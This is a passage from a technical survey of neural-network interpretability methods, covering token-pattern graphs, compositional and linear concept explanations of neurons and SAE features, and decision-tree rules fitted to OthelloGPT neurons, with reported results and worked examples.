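Long contexts are also hard for these graphs. When Foote and colleagues removed preceding tokens one by one, activations fell more gradually in later layers, so those neurons depend on more of the text. One layer 4 neuron needs "category: reptiles" near the start and then "idae", the ending of family names such as Gekkonidae, at a variable distance. Foote and colleagues present its graph as a success because it captures the important tokens and leaves out the distance. The drawing does this, but the trie matches only the distances it has stored. Skip-gram rules for attention heads avoid the problem by allowing any gap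 between two tokens.

The stored examples may also contain none of the relevant tokens. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested a feature whose 45 examples on Neuronpedia were mostly about the token "the". A scan of the whole vocabulary in six short templates found 22 tokens that activated the feature, the strongest being the programming keyword "endforeach". None of the 22 appeared in the 45 examples, so a graph built from those examples would have missed them. Scanning can also miss tokens that activate a feature only in certain contexts. In one test, none of the 255,994 candidate tokens activated the feature alone, but 39 did after the word "Despite".

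### How many components detect tokens

How much of a model this format can describe depends on how many of the model's components respond to tokens and short phrases. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons of this kind in the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time that any of one to five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings. A list of up to five tokens therefore predicts when such a neuron fires with precision and recall of about 0.95 or more, so a description in sentences is unnecessary.

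The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, well under one percent of its neurons. They are in the first half of the network, and most detect variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Different layers detect different tokens, so together they cover more than 10,000, though no layer covers more than about 1,500. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens. Larger models have more token detectors, so the approach remains useful at larger scales.

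Even a perfect list of triggers leaves out what such a neuron does when it activates. More than 80% of the token detectors push the model's internal state away from the token that triggered them. The "weather" neuron promotes likely next words such as "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. Some other OPT neurons depend on a token's position and hardly at all on the text. N2G would record whichever tokens were at those positions, and the graph would look like a meaningless mixture of tokens.

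Estimates of how many SAE features represent single tokens differ widely. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, a single token with no context was enough to activate 76% of the features. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found only 364 single-token features in all twelve layers of the same model, 91% of them in layer 0. They report this as 1.48%, which is the share of one layer's 24,576 features, but it is 0.12% of all 294,912 features.

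The two results are compatible because Dooms and Wilhelm tested whether a token is enough to activate a feature, while Cho and colleagues tested whether the feature responds to almost nothing else. Cho and colleagues counted a feature only if its strongest activation exceeded the second strongest by at least 30% of the strongest value, at least 60% of its top 20 activations were on the same word, and the token was a complete word. With looser thresholds and no complete-word rule, the count rises to 7,171, still only 2.4% of all features. A one-node graph would therefore describe few features well, but a graph with many nodes could describe a good part of what many features do.

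The SAE's training also affects these numbers. Some short sequences are millions of times more common than others in the training text, and Dooms and Wilhelm argue that an SAE uses many of its features to memorise them. When they gave the SAE a separate table with one stored vector per token, the share of features that a single token could activate fell below 5%.

Some features that seem abstract depend largely on tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) selected the 100 features in each of 22 setups that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This produced a statistically significant rise in activation for 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the setup, though some of these increases were small.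 For the remaining features, a language model wrote ordinary texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. Many of these features activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". A graph could list these phrases, but it would not match new ones of the same kind.

### Grading sparse autoencoders with token patterns

Checking a graph takes little compute, so researchers have also used N2G to compare SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) did this because measuring precision with language-model simulators takes a great deal of compute. The paper gives the example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high simulation score, although it would also wrongly predict firing on every other use of the word.

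The paper's version of N2G is simpler than the original. For each activating text, it finds the shortest ending that keeps at least half the activation, then replaces each token in turn with padding to see which positions can become wildcards. It also inserts a padding token at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on absolute position. It builds the graph from up to 16 random activations and measures recall on another 16. Random sampling removes one weakness of the original test, whose examples were all among the strongest activations.

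The method works much better for some features than for others. For a feature that fires on pranks and puns, precision was 0.97 and recall was 0.56. For a feature whose examples are mostly digits in dates, log entries and codes, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. The paper also compared ordinary SAEs with TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of ordinary SAEs and at least 0.9 times the precision.

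The same paper carried out a substitution test. The graph's prediction s for each feature replaced the real activation a, after multiplication by the constant

c = E[sa] / E[s²]

where E is an average over tokens. This is the value of c that minimises the average of (a − cs)². The SAE then turned the predicted activations into an internal state for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and the researchers measured how well the model still predicted text. It did better than with a baseline that accounts only for pairs of tokens, and larger, sparser SAEs gave better results.

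The N2G score is a biased measure of SAE quality because it favours features that depend on tokens, whether or not those are the most useful ones. Scores were better in early layers, but SAEs in later layers were better at recovering known concepts such as sentiment. Allowing more features to be active on each token made the graphs worse but, up to a point, improved the recovery of known concepts. Features that are active on a large share of tokens can also raise the score because they are easy to predict. One SAE with many such features scored well even though its features were less interpretable.

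This last problem may affect a more recent use of the method. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs that produce one set of features for each step of a model's reasoning instead of one for each token. They used N2G to compare three limits on total activation. F1 fell from 0.79 with the loosest limit to 0.53 with the tightest on school maths problems, and from 0.76 to 0.37 on code. On harder maths problems, though, F1 was higher with the tightest limit (0.64) than with the middle one (0.57). Yang and colleagues conclude that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature.

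The limit may also change how often features fire. With the loosest limit, 29% of the features were active on an average step of the school problems. A rule that always predicts firing would have an F1 of 0.45 for a feature that fires on 29% of steps. If features fire less often under a tighter limit, F1 could fall even if their patterns were equally clear. Comparing each score with that of the always-firing rule would separate the effect of firing rate from that of clarity. Yang and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, summarise each feature's patterns in a label of three to six words.

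## Logical formulas and weighted lists of concepts

Token-pattern graphs work poorly for neurons that respond to meaning, but explanations of these neurons can be built from concepts instead. People mark where each concept, such as "water" or "blue", occurs in a set of images or texts. Software then searches for the combination of concepts that best matches where a neuron is active. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this approach. The resulting formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", is called a compositional explanation. Researchers can also read formulas off decision trees trained to reproduce a neuron, but this approach searches for the formula directly.

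### How the search builds a formula

Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and alleys. The layer has 512 neurons, each with an activation for every region of the image. A neuron counted as active on a pixel if its activation there was among its highest 0.5%. Human annotators had marked which pixels in the images belong to each concept in a fixed concept inventory of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

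Network Dissection (2017) assigns each neuron the single concept with the highest IoU. Mu and Andreas search for the formula with the highest IoU among those with up to a set number of concepts. Trying every formula is impractical, because an inventory of 1,105 concepts allows about 12 billion formulas of three concepts if AND, OR and AND NOT can join them and their order counts. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search, which scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of these to every other concept in every permitted way, keeps the best ten of the longer formulas, and repeats.

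To illustrate one step with invented numbers, suppose a neuron is active on 100 image patches and the software keeps two formulas at each step instead of ten.

| Formula | Patches covered | Covered patches where the neuron is active | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| water | 200 | 60 | 60/240 = 0.25 |
| boat | 50 | 25 | 25/125 = 0.20 |
| blue | 400 | 40 | 40/460 = 0.09 |
| water AND NOT blue | 100 | 50 | 50/150 = 0.33 |
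| water OR boat | 230 | 75 | 75/255 = 0.29 |
| water AND boat | 20 | 10 | 10/110 = 0.09 |

The software keeps "water" and "boat" from the single concepts and extends both. Excluding blue helps because half of the water patches are blue but only ten of the 60 active ones are. Adding boats to water helps less because it also adds some patches where the neuron is inactive. The software keeps "water AND NOT blue" and "water OR boat" and drops "water AND boat". At the next step it would try "(water AND NOT blue) OR boat". If ten of the boat patches, five of them active, lie in water that is not blue, this formula covers 140 patches, 70 of them active, and its IoU is 70/170 = 0.41.

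### What longer formulas gained

In the scene network, the average IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept per neuron to 0.099 with up to ten. Longer formulas increased it only slightly more. Network Dissection labeled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The neuron's ten-concept formula includes pitches, courts, baseball fields and a stadium but excludes football fields, and its IoU is 0.17. The neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general, not just bullrings.

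An average IoU of 0.099 is still low, and the gain should be discounted somewhat because the search chose each formula by its score on the same images used to calculate the reported score. A search that can use more concepts will nearly always find a higher IoU, even if the extra concepts fit only chance patterns in the data. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring descriptions on data that was not used to write them.

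Longer formulas also distinguish neurons better. When each label is a single concept, 15 neurons share the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belong to one neuron. With three concepts, 97% of the formulas are unique. The neurons may be specialised, but formulas fitted to noise would be unique too.

Mu and Andreas also tested a small language model on natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The inventory contained the 2,000 most common words in the data and the parts of speech, each marked as occurring in the premise or the hypothesis, and four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. They also added an operator, NEIGHBORS, which replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning. On this task, IoU was still rising when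 formulas had more than 30 concepts.

Some of the short NLI formulas are informative. One neuron tends to fire when the premise contains "man" and the hypothesis does not. Another fires when the two sentences share most of their words. But the published example with the highest IoU, 0.586, is a neuron whose function Mu and Andreas call unclear. Its formula requires a noun in the premise and rules out "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the hypothesis. Nearly every premise contains a noun, so the formula is true of most sentence pairs. A neuron that fires on more than half of all inputs would match such a formula well whatever its function. IoU values are therefore hard to compare between neurons that fire at very different rates.

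### Interpretable neurons and accurate predictions

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured how accurate the whole model was on the inputs where that neuron was active. This accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU in the scene network (r = 0.31) and lower for such neurons in the NLI model (r = −0.60 with formulas of up to three concepts).

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" attributes the difference between scene recognition and natural language inference (NLI) to their concept inventories. Annotators of scenes mark objects and parts that matter for recognising scenes, so a neuron that matches these concepts probably tracks something useful. In NLI, whether one sentence follows from another rarely depends on a particular word, so a neuron that a few words describe well probably reflects a shortcut that the model learned from quirks in its training data. A high IoU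 is therefore a good sign only if the inventory contains concepts that a competent model ought to use.

The correlations do not show that the neurons cause the accuracy, because scenes full of clearly marked objects may be easier to classify, and neurons with a high IoU may be active on more of these scenes. Mu and Andreas came closer to a causal test by editing inputs. One formula indicated that a neuron contributing to the prediction "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". In the NLI model, one neuron detects "nobody" in the hypothesis and pushes the model towards "contradiction". When they changed the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model predicted a contradiction, although the premise does not contradict the new hypothesis.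 These are selected examples and do not give a success rate, but in them the formulas did predict how the model would respond to new inputs.

### How often beam search misses the best formula

Beam search can discard a concept that would have been useful later. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 patches that show red cars, and "red" and "car" each cover 2,000 patches. Each concept alone has an IoU of only 0.05. If the search keeps the ten best concepts and ten others score higher, it drops both and never tests "red AND car", which has an IoU of 1.

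La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often beam search misses the best formula. To find the best formula, their algorithm calculates, for each unfinished formula, the highest IoU that any extension could reach within the length limit. It discards the formula if another is certain to do better, and stops when none are left to examine. With formulas of up to three concepts and an inventory whose concepts often overlap, a beam search that kept five formulas per step missed the best one for 9% of explanations in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, all image networks.

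The loss in IoU was small. For neurons where the two searches disagreed, beam search averaged 0.073 in ResNet-18, compared with 0.077 for the optimal search. The averages were 0.046 and 0.049 in AlexNet, and 0.039 and 0.041 in DenseNet. The searches differed mostly in the content of their formulas. In each network, about three quarters or more of the disagreements involved different concepts, often with AND or AND NOT, as the red-car example would suggest.

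Some disagreements did not affect IoU. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms. They make opposite predictions about a picture of a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset provides no evidence for either. A reader of the first formula would still conclude that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms.

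Guaranteeing the optimal formula can take a long time. With the overlapping inventory, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search, while faster versions of beam search took about two. With 847 concepts that never overlap, the optimal search took a minute and a half. It slows down for neurons that no formula describes well and for text data, in which nearly every input has several concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first and saving the optimal search for neurons that look interpretable. A small gain in IoU seldom justifies an extra hour and a half per neuron, but anyone who intends to rely on the exact wording of a formula has a reason to run the optimal search.

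### Formulas for weaker activations

Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) extended the method to the rest in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They used k-means clustering to divide each neuron's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. Five searches per neuron would have taken hours, so they estimated each formula's highest possible IoU from the outlines of the marked areas and calculated the exact value only for promising formulas. On the usual top range, this cut the number of exact calculations per neuron from 39,656 to 129, and the time from about an hour to under two minutes.

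The table below gives averages for ResNet-18. For recall and precision, a neuron counts as active only where its activation is within the given range. The last column comes from 128 neurons picked at random.

| Activation range | IoU | Recall | Precision | Neurons with a default formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
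| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

The weakest activation range has the best scores and the least informative formulas. Most are combinations such as "black OR blue OR grey", which cover much of any photograph and so overlap with any large active area. La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks and got formulas of this kind for every range. They call them default formulas because the search returns them when activations are effectively random. The average IoU over all five ranges, 0.15, is nearly twice the 0.08 that three-concept formulas reach on the top 0.5% of activations, but much of the difference comes from the two weakest ranges.

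The middle ranges are more useful. One neuron responds to streets throughout, and to streets in more specific settings as the activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers estimate, in what they call a subjective judgement, that about 85% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had put the figure at 31% for the strongest activations alone. Language models may be similar, as *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes in the same neuron, with little overlap.

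### How much the strongest activations matter

Describing weak activations is worthwhile only if they affect what the network does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, another image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) on each image in a validation set. They then ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron and added up the sizes of the changes.

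The top 0.2% of images (100 images, about as many as some labeling methods examine) accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect on average. The top 2% accounted for 10%, the top 10% for 31% and the top half for 77%. An image near the top has several times the effect of an average one, but there are so few of these images that most of the effect comes from the others. The strongest images matter somewhat more in later layers, and in the last group of layers the top 10% accounted for 39%.

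These figures may exaggerate the importance of ordinary images. Many neurons contribute some amount to nearly every image, and setting the activation to zero removes this constant contribution along with the information that varies between images. Replacing the activation with its average would remove only the varying information. The total also includes many tiny changes in either direction. Still, the gap between 1.5% and 100% is so wide that a description of the top 100 images can hardly describe the neuron's role.

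### Neurons as weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng drop the division into active and inactive. Their linear explanation predicts the amount of activation from a weighted list of concepts:

s(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + … 

Here p₁(x) is the probability that the first concept is present in image x, and w₁ is its weight. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. SigLIP allows a much larger inventory of concepts, which included 6,800 English nouns.

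The software first fits a linear model to the neuron's activations with a penalty on large weights, which leaves most concepts with a weight of zero. This still leaves too many concepts to read, so a greedy search builds a shorter list. At each step it takes the ten unused concepts with the largest weights, refits a small model with each one added to the list, and keeps the concept that improves the fit most. It stops at ten concepts or when the improvement becomes too small. This takes about four seconds per neuron. The scores come from images that the fitting did not use.

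Weights can represent how strongly a neuron responds to different concepts. For example, the explanation of one ResNet-50 neuron begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The neuron activates most strongly on snow scenes and more weakly on dogs. Methods based on the top images missed the response to dogs entirely. Oikarinen and Weng treat snow and dogs as separate roles, though sled dogs may connect them. A formula such as "ski OR dog" could include both but would predict the same activation for each. Clustered formulas could separate them, but Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas with 15 concepts in all are hard to understand.

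A weighted sum adds up the effects of concepts, so it cannot make one concept's effect depend on another. For example, a neuron might fire only on water that is not blue. With weights of 1 for water and −1 for blue, the sum correctly predicts 1 for grey water and 0 for blue water, but it predicts −1 for a blue sky, where the neuron would not fire. The formula "water AND NOT blue" describes this neuron exactly.

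On ResNet-50, linear explanations with SigLIP reached an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations, compared with 0.29 for linear explanations based on human labels and 0.19 for the best of three earlier methods. The concepts came from one SigLIP model and the test predictions from another, which might favour the SigLIP version, but it kept its advantage when Oikarinen and Weng tested with a different kind of model. The earlier methods each give a neuron a single short description, so the results don't show whether a weighted sum predicts better than a formula with the same number of concepts.

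With a correlation of 0.38, the predictions would account for only about 14% of the variance in the neuron's behaviour (0.38²), even with ideal rescaling. On the substitution test, linear explanations scored an average of 0.07 out of a possible 1, while the three earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less. Linear explanations are a clear improvement, but they are not accurate enough to replace the neurons.

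### When the right concept is not in the inventory

Formulas and weighted sums can only use concepts from a predefined inventory. Mu and Andreas's search gave one neuron the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three seemingly unrelated objects that all have vertical rails in the images. The annotators had not marked vertical rails, so the search used objects that have them.

This makes unrelated lists hard to interpret. Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept formulas of 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 50 neurons detect something that the formula's words have in common, such as towers or bathrooms, and that another 10 detect a narrower version of a marked concept. In 28 cases the words looked unrelated but the images shared a visual pattern, and the remaining 40 neurons responded to at least some unrelated things. So of the 68 neurons whose formulas read wholly or partly like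 arbitrary lists, about two in five may have been detecting one thing that the inventory lacked. These counts depend on two researchers' judgement of what the images have in common, and the formula alone does not distinguish the cases.

A user who suspects that a formula is missing a concept can add the concept and search again. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) makes this easier by replacing human annotators with a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that match any phrase the user types. One neuron's formula consisted of "trade name" and similar labels, with an IoU of 0.093. The images suggested shop windows, which the dataset's annotators had not labeled. When La Rosa and Gilpin added this concept and a related one, the search included both in the formula and IoU rose. Because the search still chooses the formula, a suggested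 concept that fits the neuron worse than the existing ones has no effect.

The formulas can also change depending on whether people or a model annotate the images. La Rosa and Gilpin compared formulas from human and model annotations for the same neurons, using the same images and concept names. The two sets of formulas had similar average IoU in every activation range, but they shared 86% of their concepts in the weakest range and only 56% in the strongest. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" in one and "video player" in the other. Others arose because no available concept described the pattern, and the two searches returned different substitutes.

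An unsuitable dataset can produce an absurd description with a high score. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network trained to identify bird species, using annotated photographs of everyday scenes because no suitable annotations of birds were available. The search associated one neuron with "pool table" at an IoU of 0.328, far above the usual values for strong activations. The neuron presumably responds to some colour or texture that birds and pool tables share. In a study, 100 people rated how many of the concepts in such formulas were relevant to the task, from 1 for none to 5 for all. The formulas based on everyday scenes averaged 1.51, while those built from bird images and bird-related concepts averaged 4.30.

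A language model neuron that seems to respond to several unrelated concepts may be detecting a single word with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons in GPT-2 that detect a particular word, and found that 67% of them did not distinguish between its senses, while only 0.1% responded selectively to one sense. For example, a neuron that fires on texts about lenders and on texts about riversides may be detecting the word "bank". A description based on topics would give this neuron the formula "finance OR rivers", and a reader would think it detects two separate concepts.

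SAE features have the same problem, even for something as simple as spelling. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) searched 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B for features that fire on words beginning with a given letter. For each letter, it chose the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of such tokens. The chosen feature matched the letter in only 5% of cases. Most were broader, and the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". The features seem to detect something like "this letter near the start", a concept no one would think to put in an inventory. A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, so testing on held-out data does not always expose a description that is close but wrong.

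Zhang and colleagues also applied logical operations to the features themselves. With an F1 above 0.7, simple rules fitted 31% of the sets of tokens on which two features both fire, but only 1% to 4% of the sets on which one fires without the other. A feature for forms of "add" and a feature for sorting verbs both fire on "add", "insert" and "delete". Their AND represents editing a list, a coherent concept that neither feature represents alone.

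Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that models have concepts for which people have no words, and that researchers should coin new words for them. "This letter near the start" is closer to what they have in mind than "vertical rails", which needed only a phrase that the annotators hadn't thought of. A search for a formula or a weighted sum, however, can choose a new concept only if a person or a model can mark where it occurs.

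## Decision trees that reproduce a neuron

Searching for a formula requires someone to label where each concept occurs, and the labels are often incomplete. A board game avoids this problem because software can replay the moves and work out exactly what is on every square, so researchers have used a network trained on the game Othello to test how well short rules can describe neurons. They train a decision tree to predict a neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no tests on the board, then read a formula off the tree instead of searching for one directly.

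### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT, a network with eight layers and 25 million parameters, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move, given only the list of moves so far. It rarely predicts illegal moves, although Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives them rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

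The network's internal vectors represent the board, although the network was never given one. Researchers discovered this with probes, which are classifiers trained to read a fact from those vectors. The first successful probes were small nonlinear networks that identified the colour of the disc on each square. Simpler linear probes did poorly at this, but later work showed that they succeed if they classify each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or holding one of the opponent's discs ("theirs"). Their accuracy is over 99% on the vectors at the end of layer 4 (numbering starts at 0). The network also uses this information. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited the vectors to represent a different board, tuning the strength of the edit for each position. The network's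 predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the new board almost without error.

Earlier work had examined how OthelloGPT works out the board and chooses legal moves, and found many narrow rules. Neuron 421 in layer 1 follows one of them:

If A4 was just played AND B4 is occupied AND C4 is occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

A4, B4 and C4 are in a line, so if B4 and C4 are occupied, the move on A4 has probably trapped discs there, and they now belong to the player who just moved. The rule is sometimes wrong because it ignores the colour of the discs, and later layers then correct the mistake. The neuron does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

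Other neurons detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect about three quarters of them with an F1 above 0.99. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of computation as "bags of heuristics", in contrast to a coherent model of the game.

### Reading a formula off a tree

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fits decision trees to neurons. It describes each board position with 320 yes-or-no facts: 192 for whether each of the 64 squares is empty, mine or theirs, 64 for where the last move was, and 64 for which discs it flipped. To build a neuron's tree, the software takes positions from 6,000 games and finds the fact that best separates high activations from low ones. It then splits the positions by that fact and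 repeats the process within each group. A tree has at most four splits in a row, and so at most 16 end points, or leaves. The prediction at each leaf is the neuron's average activation over the positions that reach it. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) uses trees in the opposite direction, to predict from neurons' activations whether an input has a human-defined feature.

One pattern that Singh and colleagues use as an example is "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine". The three squares are on a diagonal, so a new disc on C0 would trap the one on D1. A tree for a neuron that detects this pattern and a longer version of it might have these leaves, with invented activations:

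| Answers on the way to the leaf | Average activation |
| --- | --- |
| C0 is not empty | 0.0 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is not theirs | 0.1 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is theirs, F3 is mine | 1.9 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is theirs, F3 is not mine | 0.2 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is not theirs, E2 is mine | 2.1 |
| C0 is empty, D1 is theirs, E2 is not theirs, E2 is not mine | 0.1 |

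The software divides the leaves into "on" and "off" with a threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. Here the leaves at 1.9 and 2.1 are on. The answers on the way to each "on" leaf form a list of conditions joined by AND, and OR joins the lists. The software also removes redundant conditions, so "E2 is not theirs AND E2 is mine" becomes "E2 is mine". The neuron's formula is then:

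(C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine) OR (C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is theirs AND F3 is mine)

A move on C0 would also be legal if D1, E2 and F3 were theirs and G4 were mine, but checking this takes five conditions. The tree puts such positions in the leaf with an average of 0.2, even if the neuron fires strongly on them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees with four questions may not capture such long conditions. Like beam search, growing a tree one question at a time is greedy, so it may miss a better tree of the same size.

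### How many neurons have a short rule

In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The neurons that short rules describe well are mostly in layers 5 and 6, where the network computes which moves are legal. An R² of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance in a neuron's activation unexplained, so many of these rules are good approximations but not exact.

Singh and colleagues compared the trees with two other methods that used the same facts about the board. Lasso regression predicts a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of a few facts, much like Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations. RIPPER, a rule-learning algorithm, builds lists of AND conditions that predict whether a neuron is on, which here means above 10% of its maximum activation. Lasso had lower R² than the trees, and RIPPER had lower F1. Lasso's lower R² is unsurprising, because an opposing disc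 on D1 makes C0 a legal move only if the right disc is behind it, and a weighted sum cannot express this dependence. RIPPER can express the same formulas as a tree, so its lower F1 is probably due to how it searches for them.

A tree might predict a neuron well by using facts that only correlate with the ones the neuron responds to. To check this, Singh and colleagues identified the squares each neuron responds to by comparing its input weights with the probe directions. The trees' most important inputs overlapped with these squares more than those of lasso or RIPPER did.

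### Replacing and removing neurons

Singh and colleagues then substituted the trees' outputs for all neurons with an R² above 0.7, first in a few layers and then in more. They left out layer 7, which simple rules do not describe well. The network still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, its performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. This shows that the trees can stand in for the neurons they predict well, but not that rules could replace a whole layer, because the other neurons ran as normal.

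A second experiment tested whether the formulas identify a neuron's function. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column, either of which would make a move there legal. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then found the neurons whose formulas are true for the target pattern, set those neurons to zero, and measured the probability the network gave the move. If the formulas are right, the probability should fall when the target pattern makes the move legal and change little when the control pattern does.

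| Measure | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 5% of its original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Probability below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

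The paper's abstract reports an effect roughly 5 to 10 times that in the controls, but this matches only the results for the 48 outer squares at the two strictest thresholds. Across all 60 squares, the target cases crossed each threshold three to four times as often as the controls. These figures are safer to rely on, because Singh and colleagues excluded the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weaker results there. They attribute the weaker results to neurons that serve several of these squares.

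The formulas pick out neurons that matter for particular patterns. But even for the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves that their method misses.

### Trees for sparse features

About half of the layer 5 neurons have no good short rule, perhaps because they combine several unrelated rules. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026), a UCLA master's thesis in statistics, applied trees to sparse features instead of neurons. It used a smaller, six-layer network that played random games on a 6 × 6 board. Zhang trained an SAE and a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder also has a large dictionary of sparse features, but it learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, so its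 features describe what the layer computes.

Zhang's trees predicted whether a feature was active and could use about 700 yes-or-no facts, including the contents of the squares, earlier moves, the directions of flips, the stage of the game and the number of legal moves. The trees were at most ten questions deep, and Zhang kept the shallowest one with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none reached that.

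| Layer | Transcoder features with F1 > 0.99 | Transcoder features with F1 > 0.90 | SAE features with F1 > 0.99 | SAE features with F1 > 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% | 61% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% | 43% |

A typical layer 0 rule is that nobody has yet played on square 22 or 27. One in layer 1 detects the end of the game, when the board has at least 28 discs and fewer than three moves are legal. In later layers, fairly accurate rules remain common but nearly exact ones become rare. In layer 5, 71% of transcoder features have an F1 above 0.90, more than in layers 2 to 4. The trees there are mostly deep, though, and Zhang does not consider them readable. Zhang also removed the least active transcoder features until the network's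 accuracy began to fall. The network needed 800 features in layer 5, and only two of them had an F1 above 0.99.

The F1 scores probably overstate how well the trees would do in ordinary games, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions where a feature was active and inactive. A tree that classifies 99% of each kind correctly has an F1 of 0.99 on this balanced sample. If the feature is active in only 1% of ordinary positions, half of the tree's predicted activations there will be false, and its F1 will be 0.66.

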